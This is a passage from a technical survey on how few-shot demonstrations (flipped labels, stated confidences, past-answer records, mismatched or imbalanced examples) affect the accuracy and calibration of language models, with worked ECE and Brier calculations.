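whenever accuracy a is below 50%. For text-davinci-002 this gives an average ECE of at least 0.275 against the truth. It would be 0.775 if the model were fully confident. Against the flipped rule it was right 77.5% of the time, so its calibration could have been anywhere from perfect to 22.5 points too confident, or up to 27.5 points too cautious, judging by mean confidence alone.

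Newer measurements from a single model family support the effect of size. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) measured the log probability of the label that the demonstrations call for minus that of the other label. With flipped labels, this margin rose with size across models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so the larger models' preference shifted toward the flipped label. The margin doesn't show whether the models' confidence was well calibrated.

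Results for a given model size may also depend on when training stopped. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on flipped labels throughout pretraining, using eight sentiment and topic datasets. The models frequently switched between the usual labels and the flipped ones. On IMDB film reviews, small models consistently kept to the usual labels, while large ones often followed the demonstrations. Because models can switch during pretraining, comparing one finished model of each size could exaggerate or hide an effect of size.

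### Flipped labels in newer open models

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that models of this size cannot learn flipped labels. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every experiment. But he defines this as the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which no answer can do, so the rate would be zero even for a model that had learned the flipped rule perfectly.

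His accuracies are more informative. These are for SST-2, scored against the truth:

| Model | No demonstrations | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (base) | 90.5% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.4% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
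| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

With eight flipped demonstrations, the LLaMA base model followed the flipped rule in 62.6% of its answers, so it responded to the flipped labels but was far from learning the rule perfectly. The two-rule learner would have reversed every answer after two demonstrations, whereas these models changed gradually and were still changing at eight, the most tested. The instruction in Krishna Kumar's prompts may have slowed this change, since it asked for the review's sentiment and so contradicted the flipped labels.

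The comparison between the two LLaMA models agrees with the finding that instruction tuning makes models less likely to follow flipped labels. On four of the five two-label datasets, the base model ended with lower accuracy against the true labels than the instruction-tuned model. The effect of model size was less clear. Gemma-3-4B kept to the usual labels more consistently than both the 12-billion-parameter version and the 1-billion-parameter version, which scored 66.9%.

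Several of these models split their answers almost evenly between the two rules. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the true labels 47.4% of the time and the flipped labels 52.6% of the time. If its mean confidence was still 90%, its ECE was at least 0.37 against either set of labels. If its confidence had dropped to about 50%, it may have been well calibrated to both. Krishna Kumar recorded only the answers, and distinguishing these cases would require the label probabilities from the same experiment.

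Other recent tests that score models on following the prompt have had mixed results. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all its models, including two with about 1.3 billion parameters or fewer, could learn flipped labels on tasks that involve understanding a given text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ability requires a minimum model size. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "Yes" and "No" on a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Demonstrations alone worked badly, and further training of the weights worked much better.

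Flipped demonstrations can also be worse than none, as they were on SST-2. In *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026), which tested models on predicting properties of short protein chains, performance was worse with flipped labels than with no examples in 22 of 25 combinations of model and task. Min and colleagues had earlier found that demonstrations usually helped even when all their labels were wrong. None of these tests includes results on confidence, and the named models are small open ones, so the tests are weak evidence about current commercial models or models that reason before answering.

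### Copying the wrong label

A model that loses accuracy with flipped labels could be copying the wrong labels or choosing at random. This matters for calibration because a model can copy with high confidence but should be less confident when it chooses at random. Two-label tasks can't distinguish copying from random choice because they have only one wrong label.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested whether models copy wrong labels, using tasks with more than two labels. They permuted the labels, so that all inputs of one class carried the same wrong label, and gave 11 models up to 40 demonstrations. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J chose the wrong label that matched the permutation about twice as often as it did initially, so it was copying at least part of the time.

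The accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels tended to widen as demonstrations were added. For GPT-J, the gap was 28 points at 40 demonstrations. It was about half as large when the errors were inconsistent, at 15 points for random labels and 12 points when half of the labels were correct.

Krishna Kumar's results suggest that eight demonstrations may be too few for consistent copying. On AG News with flipped labels, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the demonstrated wrong label 20.8%, only slightly more than the roughly 18% for each of the two remaining labels. Copying was clearer on MNLI, a three-label task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the model gave the demonstrated wrong label 27.0% of the time and the other wrong label 14.1%.

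Halawi and colleagues report accuracies that are "calibrated" only in the sense that they are corrected for prompt bias. On a two-label task, they count an answer as right if the model gives the true label a higher probability than that label's median probability over the dataset, so the threshold need not be 50%. The scored answer therefore need not be the most probable one, so the lower bound on ECE from the previous paragraphs on model size doesn't apply to these accuracies.

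### What happens inside the model

Halawi and colleagues also obtained predictions from intermediate layers by applying the model's final output step to them. Accuracy with correct and permuted demonstrations was similar in the early layers and then diverged sharply, around layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J. Removing the layers after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy over 14 tasks from 37.4% to 47.7% with permuted labels, and lowered it only from 65.5% to 64.0% with correct labels. In the larger GPT-NeoX, the gain with permuted labels was less than one percentage point, within statistical error, so stopping at a fixed layer isn't a dependable remedy.

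Attention heads in the late layers seem to cause much of the copying. Removing five of them from GPT-J, about 1% of the total, shrank the accuracy gap by 39% on average and had almost no effect when the labels were correct. Halawi and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the earlier predictions, not whether their confidence is more trustworthy. The probabilities read from middle layers are not necessarily calibrated, since training adjusts only the final probabilities.

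*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found a similar sequence in newer models with a more extreme prompt, in which all eight demonstrations had the same label and the right answer was the other one. In Llama-3.2-1B, predictions read from the middle layers were right almost every time, but by layer 14 none were. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time when seven of the eight demonstrations had the wrong label, and never when all eight did. When accuracy on a two-label task is zero, ECE on those questions is at least 0.5.

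A model that always repeats the demonstrated label would also produce this behaviour without using a flipped rule, and would be right on every question whose answer is that label. Liu tested mainly questions where such a model is wrong, so the ECE over a balanced test set could be lower. Prompts with few demonstrations are worth checking for flipped examples of both classes, because without both, a model that seems to have learned the flipped rule may only be repeating a label.

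Gao and Gao's account of how models look up labels suggests why confidence in a flipped rule might level off. In the models they examined, certain attention heads attend to demonstrations whose inputs match the class of the question and copy their labels. When the labels are ordinary words for the classes, the meaning of those words also affects the answer, through parts of the model outside this lookup. This effect adds to the lookup's when the labels are the usual ones and opposes it when they are flipped. As an invented example, if the lookup contributes 2 to the margin and word meaning contributes 1, the usual labels give a margin of 3, or 95% confidence, while flipped labels give a margin of 1, or 73%.

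More demonstrations may not remove this difference, because Gao and Gao found that each of these heads has a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, and adding demonstrations only divides it further. The lookup's contribution could then stop growing, instead of increasing with each demonstration as evidence does for the two-rule learner. If the influence of word meaning remained, the model would stay less confident in the flipped rule however many demonstrations it was given. Gao and Gao established this limit mainly with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" and at most a few dozen demonstrations, so whether it explains the plateau in the LLaMA and Falcon models is still a conjecture.

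## Demonstrations that state a confidence, including confident-only ones

The demonstrations discussed so far pair a question with an answer but give no confidence. A demonstration can also include one, as in "924, confidence 59%", so that the model adds a confidence to its own answers. Such demonstrations mainly affect the confidence the model states.

How much demonstrations with stated confidences help depends on their number and the information they carry. In 2022, fifty examples with carefully estimated confidences made GPT-3 much better calibrated, at least under a generous reading of its confidence. Three examples made little difference to newer models on an easy task and made one of them clearly worse on a harder task. Giving a model a record of its past answers, with the confidence and outcome of each, lowered its overconfidence by about four points on average.

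### What the examples can teach

| What a demonstration contains | Example, for "What is 877 + 47?" | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 924, confidence 59% | Which kinds of question call for low confidence |
| Answer, confidence and outcome | 924, confidence 59%, correct | How far past confidence was from past accuracy |
| Answer that always sounds certain | 924, confidence 100% | A habit of certainty |

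All of these demonstrations also teach a format, here a percentage after the answer. Learning when to be unsure is harder than learning the format, because the model has to connect the stated confidence to some feature of the question.

In an invented example, half of the test questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 30% right. Its demonstrations are perfect, with a confidence of 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. The model could use them in several ways:

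| Confidence that the model states | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on easy questions, 30% on hard ones | 60% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
| 60% on every question | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 30%, copied at random | 60% | 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.50 |
| 95% on every question | 95% | 0.35 | 0.363 | 0.50 |

A model that copies confidence values from the examples at random is almost as badly calibrated as one that always states 95%, even though the examples are perfect and the model's mean confidence equals its accuracy. Mean confidence alone therefore can't show whether a model has learned from the examples or only copied them.

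### Fifty arithmetic examples with GPT-3

Lin and colleagues tested this with CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task. Each demonstration contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence. To set the confidence, they gave GPT-3 100 questions of the same kind and difficulty, without demonstrations, and used the share it answered correctly. In one of their prompts, the task is to round 57,368 to the nearest 100. The answer given, 57,400, is correct, but its stated confidence is 19% because GPT-3 got only 19% of such questions right.

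The demonstrations covered addition, subtraction and a few related tasks. The test questions came from two other sets, one on multiplication and division and one of questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3's answers to the test questions were fixed in advance, so the demonstrations could change its confidence but not its accuracy. Experiments that vary the number of ordinary demonstrations can't separate effects on confidence from effects on accuracy this cleanly.

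Lin and colleagues drew a new random set of 1 to 50 demonstrations for each test question. With few demonstrations, GPT-3 was visibly uncalibrated on both test sets. Its calibration began to improve at 25 demonstrations, and at 50 its calibration curves were close to those of models fine-tuned on more than 2,500 examples. Lin and colleagues report these results as curves, without scores for each number of demonstrations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

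Whether coming close to the fine-tuned models is impressive depends on the test set:

| Source of confidence | Several answers: Brier | Several answers: calibration error | Multiply and divide: Brier | Multiply and divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to state a number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |
| Token probability, no demonstrations | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |

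On multiplication and division, the fine-tuned model did no better by Brier score than a constant confidence, and its calibration error was more than twice as high. (This calibration error resembles ECE, but every bin holds the same number of answers.) Matching the fine-tuned model on these tasks with 50 demonstrations would therefore be weak evidence of good calibration.

The questions with several right answers are a better test. The constant in the table is GPT-3's average accuracy on the training questions, about 26% when calculated from the published scores. GPT-3 answered about 58% of the questions with several answers correctly, so if it had learned only the typical confidence in its demonstrations, it would have been about 31 points underconfident. The fine-tuned model's error was about half that, and GPT-3's error with 50 demonstrations was close to the fine-tuned model's, so GPT-3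 had probably learned something about which questions it could answer.

Fifty examples can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already had internal features related to its chance of being right, and that the examples helped it identify the task as reporting them. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found such a feature in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. A single direction in its activations correlated at 0.80 with how often it answered questions correctly over repeated attempts, although the prompt hadn't asked for a confidence.

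The confidences in these demonstrations were also unusually precise estimates of accuracy. An accuracy of 59% measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A model shown only whether each answer was right or wrong would need about 100 demonstrations of the same kind of question to estimate that rate equally well.

### How expected-value decoding flatters the result

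Normally a model writes a single number and the reader takes that as its confidence. In the experiment with 1 to 50 demonstrations, Lin and colleagues instead looked at GPT-3's five most probable next tokens and averaged the numbers they stood for, weighted by their probabilities. They call this expected-value decoding. Suppose GPT-3 gives a probability of 0.4 to "90%", 0.3 to "50%" and 0.3 to "20%". If it writes its most probable token, the reader sees 90%, but the experiment records

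$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 50\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 57\%.$$

Averaging can completely hide copying. The model that copies 90% or 30% at random has an ECE of 0.30. Expected-value decoding records its confidence as 60% on every question, which equals its accuracy, so its ECE falls to zero. A reader would still see the same useless 90% or 30% in the model's answers.

The Brier score benefits as well. If the written confidence C varies randomly with mean m, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

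$$\mathbb{E}\,(C-y)^2 = (m-y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(C).$$

Averaging removes the variance term, so it always beats drawing the number at random. It isn't guaranteed to beat writing the most probable number, but for the fine-tuned model it slightly lowered the calibration error on questions with several answers, from 0.164 to 0.146. According to Lin and colleagues, the difference between the two ways of reading confidence is larger with few examples.

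The comparison at 50 demonstrations used averaging for the prompted model but not for the fine-tuned one, which favours the prompted model. Averaging also needs token probabilities, so the result mixes stated confidence with token-probability confidence. Someone who only sees GPT-3's replies will probably see worse calibration than the curves show.

### Three examples with newer models

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tried three examples with open models released in 2025. Before each model answered a question, they asked how likely it was to be correct, and then measured how often it was right in 100 attempts. The score is the average of (sᵢ − μᵢ)², where sᵢ is the stated confidence and μᵢ is the share of correct attempts. An ordinary Brier score compares confidence with the outcome of one attempt, so it would be higher by the average of μᵢ(1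 − μᵢ).

They used TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in words. Lower scores are better:

| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, three examples | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0444 | 0.0423 | 0.2717 | 0.2802 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0455 | 0.0429 | 0.2459 | 0.2724 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0247 | 0.0237 | 0.1204 | 0.1217 |

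The examples helped all three models slightly on GSM8K and harmed all three on TriviaQA. Most of the changes are small enough to be noise, since the test sets had only 1,319 and 1,000 questions and no error estimates were reported. The exception is Qwen3-8B, which worsened by 0.027 on TriviaQA.

Calibration had little room to improve on GSM8K, where the models were right in 93% to 96% of attempts and their stated confidence already had an ECE below 0.02. There was more room on TriviaQA, where they were right in 49% to 65% of attempts and the ECE was between 0.17 and 0.32.

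Olmo and Qwen3-8B would have scored better on TriviaQA by stating the same confidence for every question. If that confidence equals the model's average accuracy a, the score is the average of μᵢ² minus a². Since each μᵢ lies between 0 and 1, μᵢ² ≤ μᵢ, so the score is at most a(1 − a). This bound is 0.250 for Olmo and 0.239 for Qwen3-8B, both better than the scores the models achieved with or without examples. Refitting Qwen3-8B's stated confidences afterwards, using training questions, lowered its score to 0.166, so they did contain usable information.

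A general rise in confidence would explain the pattern, because it would do no harm where a model is right 94% of the time but would worsen calibration where it is right half of the time. This explanation is a guess, since Yang and colleagues give only overall scores for this comparison, not the mean confidence with and without examples.

The results are consistent with those for GPT-3, which was also poorly calibrated with only a few examples. They don't show whether 25 or 50 examples would help a newer model. The format may matter too, because Yang and colleagues asked for confidence before an answer, while GPT-3 rated an answer already in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, Miao and Ungar found that the internal directions for stated confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence (a cosine similarity of up to 0.26). When it had to rate its confidence and solve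 the problem in the same reply, the similarity was negative (as low as −0.63).

Some current commercial models may have less to gain from demonstrations. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on TriviaQA without demonstrations. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.029 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5. These values are imprecise because they come from 99 questions, on which the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively.

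In the same experiment, Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The stated values changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. A test that adds demonstrations and also rewords the request for a confidence could therefore show a difference of this size from the rewording alone.

### A record of past answers and outcomes

A prompt can include what happened when the model was confident before, instead of telling it how confident it should have been. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first had each model play a game of 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For each question, the model chose one of four answers and gave a confidence between 25% and 99%. It then received a score based on a logarithmic rule, which is proper in the same sense as the Brier score. At 90% confidence,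 a right answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, the gain was 60 points and the loss was 187.

The record of the game went before every test question. For each round, it listed the chosen answer, the confidence, the correct answer and the score, along with running totals. It also labelled the model "OVERCONFIDENT" if its mean confidence was more than five points above its accuracy, "UNDERCONFIDENT" if it was more than five points below, and "WELL-CALIBRATED" otherwise. The full method added the instruction "Let's think step by step." after the question.

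Fang and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, o3-mini, Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-20B on GSM8K, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions with ten options each. They ran every combination five times with 500 questions. Averaged over models and tasks, the results were:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record of the game | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
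| Step-by-step instruction | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Record and instruction | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The full method lowered ECE by 58%, but the step-by-step instruction alone achieved four fifths of that reduction, mostly by making the models more accurate. Accuracy rose by 14.3 points and ECE fell by 14.5, about what would happen if overconfident models gave more correct answers with the same confidence.

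The record instead changed the models' confidence. Adding it to the step-by-step instruction lowered ECE by 3.6 points, while accuracy fell by 0.4 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence must have fallen by about 4 points. The improvement is small for a prompt with 50 scored examples. Without any record, asking each model afterwards whether its answer was right and using its probability of answering "Yes" as the confidence gave a lower average ECE (0.218) than the record did (0.279).

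LLaMA-3.1-8B on GSM8K is the clearest case in which the record did not fix a model's overconfidence. Without the step-by-step instruction, the model got about 12% of the problems right. Reading the record, which held about 50 of its own past bets on a different kind of question, lowered its ECE from 0.833 to 0.770. At an accuracy of 11.8%, that ECE implies a mean confidence between 65% and 89%, so the model was still grossly overconfident.

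The record also made confidence less useful for ranking answers in the two models that needed the record least. AUROC fell from 0.712 to 0.684 for o3-mini and from 0.736 to 0.701 for gpt-oss-20B when Fang and colleagues added the record to the step-by-step instruction. Lowering every confidence by the same amount would have left AUROC unchanged, so the record must have changed some confidences more than others, often in ways that worsened the ranking.

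### What in the record makes a difference

Longer records didn't reliably improve calibration. Fang and colleagues tested games of 10, 25, 50 and 100 rounds with LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, and no length was best in every case. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, ECE on GSM8K was 0.077 after 10 rounds and 0.106 after 50, and ECE on MMLU-Pro was 0.329 after 50 rounds and 0.382 after 100.

Ten outcomes are too few to learn how confident to be on different questions. If a model is right half of the time, its measured accuracy over ten questions has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so ten outcomes can reveal severe overconfidence but little else. The models may therefore have learned only to be less confident in general, which they could have learned from the label "OVERCONFIDENT" without any examples.

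A comparison of scoring rules also suggests that the models didn't learn from the scores themselves. As an alternative to the logarithmic rule, Fang and colleagues awarded c − 1/4 points for a right answer at confidence c and took away the same number for a wrong one. They call this rule strictly proper, but it isn't. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score is

$$q\left(c-\tfrac14\right) - (1-q)\left(c-\tfrac14\right) = (2q-1)\left(c-\tfrac14\right).$$

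Whenever q is above one half, a model maximizes its score by stating the highest confidence allowed, so one that is 60% sure should state 99%. Models that tried to maximize their score would have become more overconfident, yet average ECE was only 0.011 worse than with the logarithmic rule. The models were probably responding instead to the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, or to the label.

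None of the three ablations in *REHEARSE* shuffles the outcomes or replaces them with false ones. Either change would show whether the models use the history. If a record with shuffled outcomes worked as well as the original, the benefit would be coming from its totals and label.

Outcomes also have to be marked correctly. When Meyer and colleagues checked their two models' apparent errors by hand, they found that automatic marking had rejected four correct answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek Flash's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% after they corrected these marks and excluded one disputed question. A record built from the automatic marks would have made the model look less accurate than it was and could have taught it to be underconfident. This problem is less likely with multiple-choice questions like those in the game.

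### Copying the displayed confidence

When Lin and colleagues used a fixed set of demonstrations, GPT-3 tended to imitate the most recent one and its results varied widely, so they drew a new set for every question. In one of their prompts, the last demonstration is a wrong answer with a confidence of 0%, followed by the test question 5 × 145 with the correct answer, 725. A model that copies the last confidence would give this correct answer 0%.

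Drawing new demonstrations spreads such errors over many questions, and expected-value decoding smooths them further. Most prompt writers use the same examples every time, so the last displayed confidence could shift all their answers in the same direction, and the published result for 50 random demonstrations may be too optimistic for them.

Even partly copying the confidence values in the demonstrations has a large effect. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 70% its own estimate and 30% the last value in the prompt. If its own estimate is an accurate 80%, it states 56% when the last demonstration shows 0%, and 86% when it shows 100%. Reversing the order of the demonstrations is an easy way to check for copying, because order shouldn't affect the confidence of a model that has learned which questions are hard.

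The fine-tuned GPT-3 also seemed to state only the exact percentages that had appeared in its training examples. When Lin and colleagues replaced the five confidence words, from "lowest" to "highest", with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", the names worked very slightly better. The model evidently learned what each label meant from the questions paired with it, although this took thousands of training examples rather than a prompt.

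Models may copy the confidence stated in demonstrations because they represent stated confidence separately from accuracy. Miao and Ungar found that the two lay in nearly perpendicular directions in Qwen2.5-7B, so a prompt could change one without the other. They found the confidence direction by adding notes to the prompt, such as one telling the model to assume it was probably wrong. Moving Llama-3.1-8B's activations along this direction changed its mean stated confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%. Demonstrations that state high confidence might move a model along the same direction whatever the question, but Miao and Ungar tested instructions, not demonstrations, and only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

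### Demonstrations that always sound certain

Most ordinary demonstrations already sound certain. In a prompt for labelling film reviews, for example, the answers are "Positive" or "Negative", never "probably positive". A model that follows this style will answer every question without hedging, whether or not its answer-token probabilities are high.

Adding a confidence of 100% to each example makes the certainty explicit. If all the answers shown are right, that confidence is well calibrated for the examples themselves. The problem is that people normally choose correct answers for demonstrations, and a set without mistakes can't show when a model is likely to make one.

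Lowering the displayed confidence doesn't fix this. Twenty answers with a confidence of 60% should include about eight wrong ones. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so twenty correct examples would display severe underconfidence. Mixed confidences are believable only if some answers are wrong. Lin and colleagues met this condition by using GPT-3's own answers, including its mistakes. But wrong answers in a prompt can also lower accuracy, as they did in the experiments with wrong labels.

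Certain-sounding language can also occur in the question itself. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) reports experiments that inserted expressions of certainty and uncertainty, in words and in numbers, into trivia prompts. It concludes that models have shortcomings in interpreting such expressions. Because the prompts contained no demonstrations, the experiments test how a model reacts to a confident phrase, but not whether seeing repeated confident answers makes it answer confidently too.

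In Liu's experiment, a single demonstration with a different label was enough to stop Qwen3-8B from always repeating the majority label. Similarly, a model might state 100% confidence simply because every demonstration does. If so, including one or two demonstrations with low confidence could make a large difference. Confidence may not behave like labels, though, because a model can work out a label from the input, whereas choosing a confidence requires it to judge its own ability.

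How much always stating high confidence hurts a model's calibration depends on the difficulty of the task. If a model always states 95%, its ECE is the difference between 95% and its accuracy. Based on the accuracies in Yang and colleagues' experiment, that would be about 0.02 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and 0.46 on TriviaQA. Confident-only demonstrations would therefore look harmless if tested only on an easy benchmark.

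### "I don't know" as a demonstrated answer

Some demonstrations can decline to answer. From these a model could learn how often to decline, or when. Learning only how often is of little use. If a model is right on a share a of all questions and declines a share r of them at random, it is still right on a share a of those it answers. If it declines only questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the rest is

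$$\frac{a}{1-r}, \qquad r \le 1-a.$$

With a = 70% and r = 20%, that is 87.5% instead of 70%. A prompt in which a fifth of the examples decline could produce either result.

Declining can also improve ECE without changing any stated confidence. If the model in the same example states 95% whenever it answers, its ECE is 0.25 when it answers everything and 0.075 when it declines the right questions. A model could also get a low ECE by declining almost everything, so an evaluation should report the share of questions answered along with the ECE.

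Demonstrations that answer "I don't know" need to use questions the model can't answer. A person writing them will probably choose questions that seem obscure to people, but the model may know the answers. Lin and colleagues solved the same problem for stated confidence by first measuring GPT-3's accuracy. For "I don't know" demonstrations, one could ask the model each question many times and use the ones it usually gets wrong.

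### Separating a learned mapping from copying

To isolate the effect of displayed confidence, an experiment has to keep the questions, answers, order and number of demonstrations the same and change only the confidence values. Five versions of a prompt would cover the main possibilities:

| Confidence values in the demonstrations | What a comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| The model's measured accuracy on each kind of question | Reference for the others |
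| The same values, shuffled among the examples | Whether the model uses their link to the questions |
| The average of those values in every example | Whether varied numbers matter at all |
| 95% in every example | Whether the model picks up a habit of certainty |
| 20% in every example | Whether it picks up low confidence as easily |

The shuffled version is the most useful control. It has the same format and average confidence as the reference, so only a model that has learned which questions are hard should do better with the reference. The examples should include the model's own mistakes, for the reason given above. Varying the share of "I don't know" answers needs a separate test, with the same number of them placed either on questions the model usually gets wrong or on random ones.

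The experiment should fix the test answers in advance, as was done for GPT-3, so that any change in calibration comes from confidence. A second run could let the model answer freely, to test whether confident examples also change its answers and their token probabilities. Scoring has to use the number the model writes. Expected-value decoding could be added for comparison, and a large difference between the written number and the expected value would be a sign of copying.

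Each version needs several orders and wordings, and a fairly large test set. If the difference between two versions' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the average difference over 1,000 questions has a standard error of 0.006. That is small enough to detect a change as large as Qwen3-8B's on TriviaQA, but not the changes of 0.001 to 0.003 on GSM8K. If shuffling the confidence values makes no detectable difference, the examples have taught the model a format and perhaps an average level of confidence, which a single sentence of instruction might also do.

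## Demonstrations that differ from the test questions

Most of the experiments described so far took their demonstrations and test questions from the same dataset. Someone writing a prompt for real use often can't do this, because the available examples may come from another dataset or topic, contain the labels in different proportions, or have little in common with the question being asked.

GPT-3 was about as well calibrated with examples from a related dataset as with examples from the same dataset as the test questions. An unrepresentative mix of labels harms calibration more, because it pushes predictions toward the label that is overrepresented in the prompt and can cause overconfidence and underconfidence at the same time. Choosing examples similar to each question lowers calibration error on average, though not on every task.

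### Examples from another dataset

Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 demonstrations from Natural Questions and tested it on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. For comparison, they also tested it with demonstrations from the same dataset as the test questions.

| Test questions | Demonstrations | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 73.8% | 0.038 | 0.159 |
| TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 73.0% | 0.016 | 0.152 |
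| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 29.8% | 0.250 | 0.235 |
| HotpotQA | Natural Questions | 27.7% | 0.241 | 0.252 |

ECE was slightly lower with the mismatched examples on both test sets, by 0.022 and 0.009. These differences don't show that mismatched examples are better, because they are much smaller than the changes GPT-3 showed between shot counts, and no ECE value comes with a spread over different sets of examples.

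On HotpotQA, switching from HotpotQA examples to Natural Questions examples made the Brier score worse but not ECE. Giving every answer a confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy would have scored 0.209 with the HotpotQA examples and 0.200 with the Natural Questions examples. GPT-3's confidence scored worse than this by 0.026 and 0.052 respectively, so the mismatch doubled the gap. The most likely reason is that its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which ECE doesn't measure. Another possible reason is that its confidence errors grew on some answers and shrank on others, which can worsen the Brier score because it squares each error.

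The test questions affected calibration far more than the source of the demonstrations did. With demonstrations from Natural Questions, the ECE values imply that GPT-3's mean confidence was between 71% and 75% on TriviaQA and at most 52% on HotpotQA. Its confidence was therefore at least about 20 points lower on HotpotQA, the harder set, while its accuracy was 45 points lower. Since Si and colleagues found that most of the calibration error was overconfidence, the drop in confidence was probably not much more than 20 points.

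For comparison, Si and colleagues used DPR-BERT, a much smaller model trained on Natural Questions that looks for answers in retrieved passages. Its ECE was 0.294 on Natural Questions, 0.331 on TriviaQA and 0.457 on HotpotQA, so the change of dataset added only 0.037 and 0.163. Comparing GPT-3 with DPR-BERT on the last two datasets alone therefore exaggerates GPT-3's robustness to the change. If DPR-BERT was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence stayed between 65% and 70% on all three datasets, even though its accuracy fell from 36% on Natural Questions to 24% on HotpotQA.

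### How hard a test this is

These three datasets are fairly similar. All contain factual questions in English with short answers, and GPT-3 had to answer them from memory, so examples from one dataset show the right format for the others. HotpotQA differs most, because its questions require combining several facts, and it is also the dataset where the Brier score got worse.

Si and colleagues tried a wider range of topics with MRQA, a collection of reading tasks in which the model gets a passage that contains the answer. Its test sets include biomedical questions. GPT-3's average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 77.2 whether the eight demonstrations came from the original datasets or from each new dataset. This suggests that the demonstrations mainly showed GPT-3 what to do with a passage, for which the topic hardly matters. They didn't report confidence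 for this test.

They also gave GPT-3 ordinary demonstrations before test questions that other researchers had made deliberately difficult. Accuracy fell from 84.2% on standard language tasks to 69.3% on AdvGLUE, which alters the sentences in those tasks to mislead models. Another test required GPT-3 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy fell from 83.5% on ordinary pairs to 73.7% on pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. If GPT-3's confidence was already too high on the easy versions and stayed the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 15 points on AdvGLUE and 10 points on the question pairs. The demonstrations were all easy, so they gave no indication that the test questions would be harder.

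### A different balance of labels

Suppose 75% of the film reviews in a prompt are positive, but only half of the test reviews are. A learner that takes its base rate from the prompt starts each test review with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of "Positive", then multiplies those odds by the strength of the evidence in the review. With the correct starting odds of 1 to 1, its answer would depend only on that evidence.

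If the text of a review is completely ambiguous, the right probability for "Positive" is 50%, but the learner gives it 75%. If the text favors "Negative" by 3 to 1, the right probability for "Negative" is 75%, but the learner's odds cancel out and it gives both labels 50%. The table shows five kinds of review that are equally common in the test set:

| Evidence for positive : negative | Right probability of "Positive" | Learner's probability | Learner's answer | Confidence | Accuracy |
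|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 96% | Positive | 96% | 90% |
| 3 : 1 | 75% | 90% | Positive | 90% | 75% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 75% | Positive | 75% | 50% |
| 1 : 3 | 25% | 50% | Either, at random | 50% | 50% |
| 1 : 9 | 10% | 25% | Negative | 75% | 90% |

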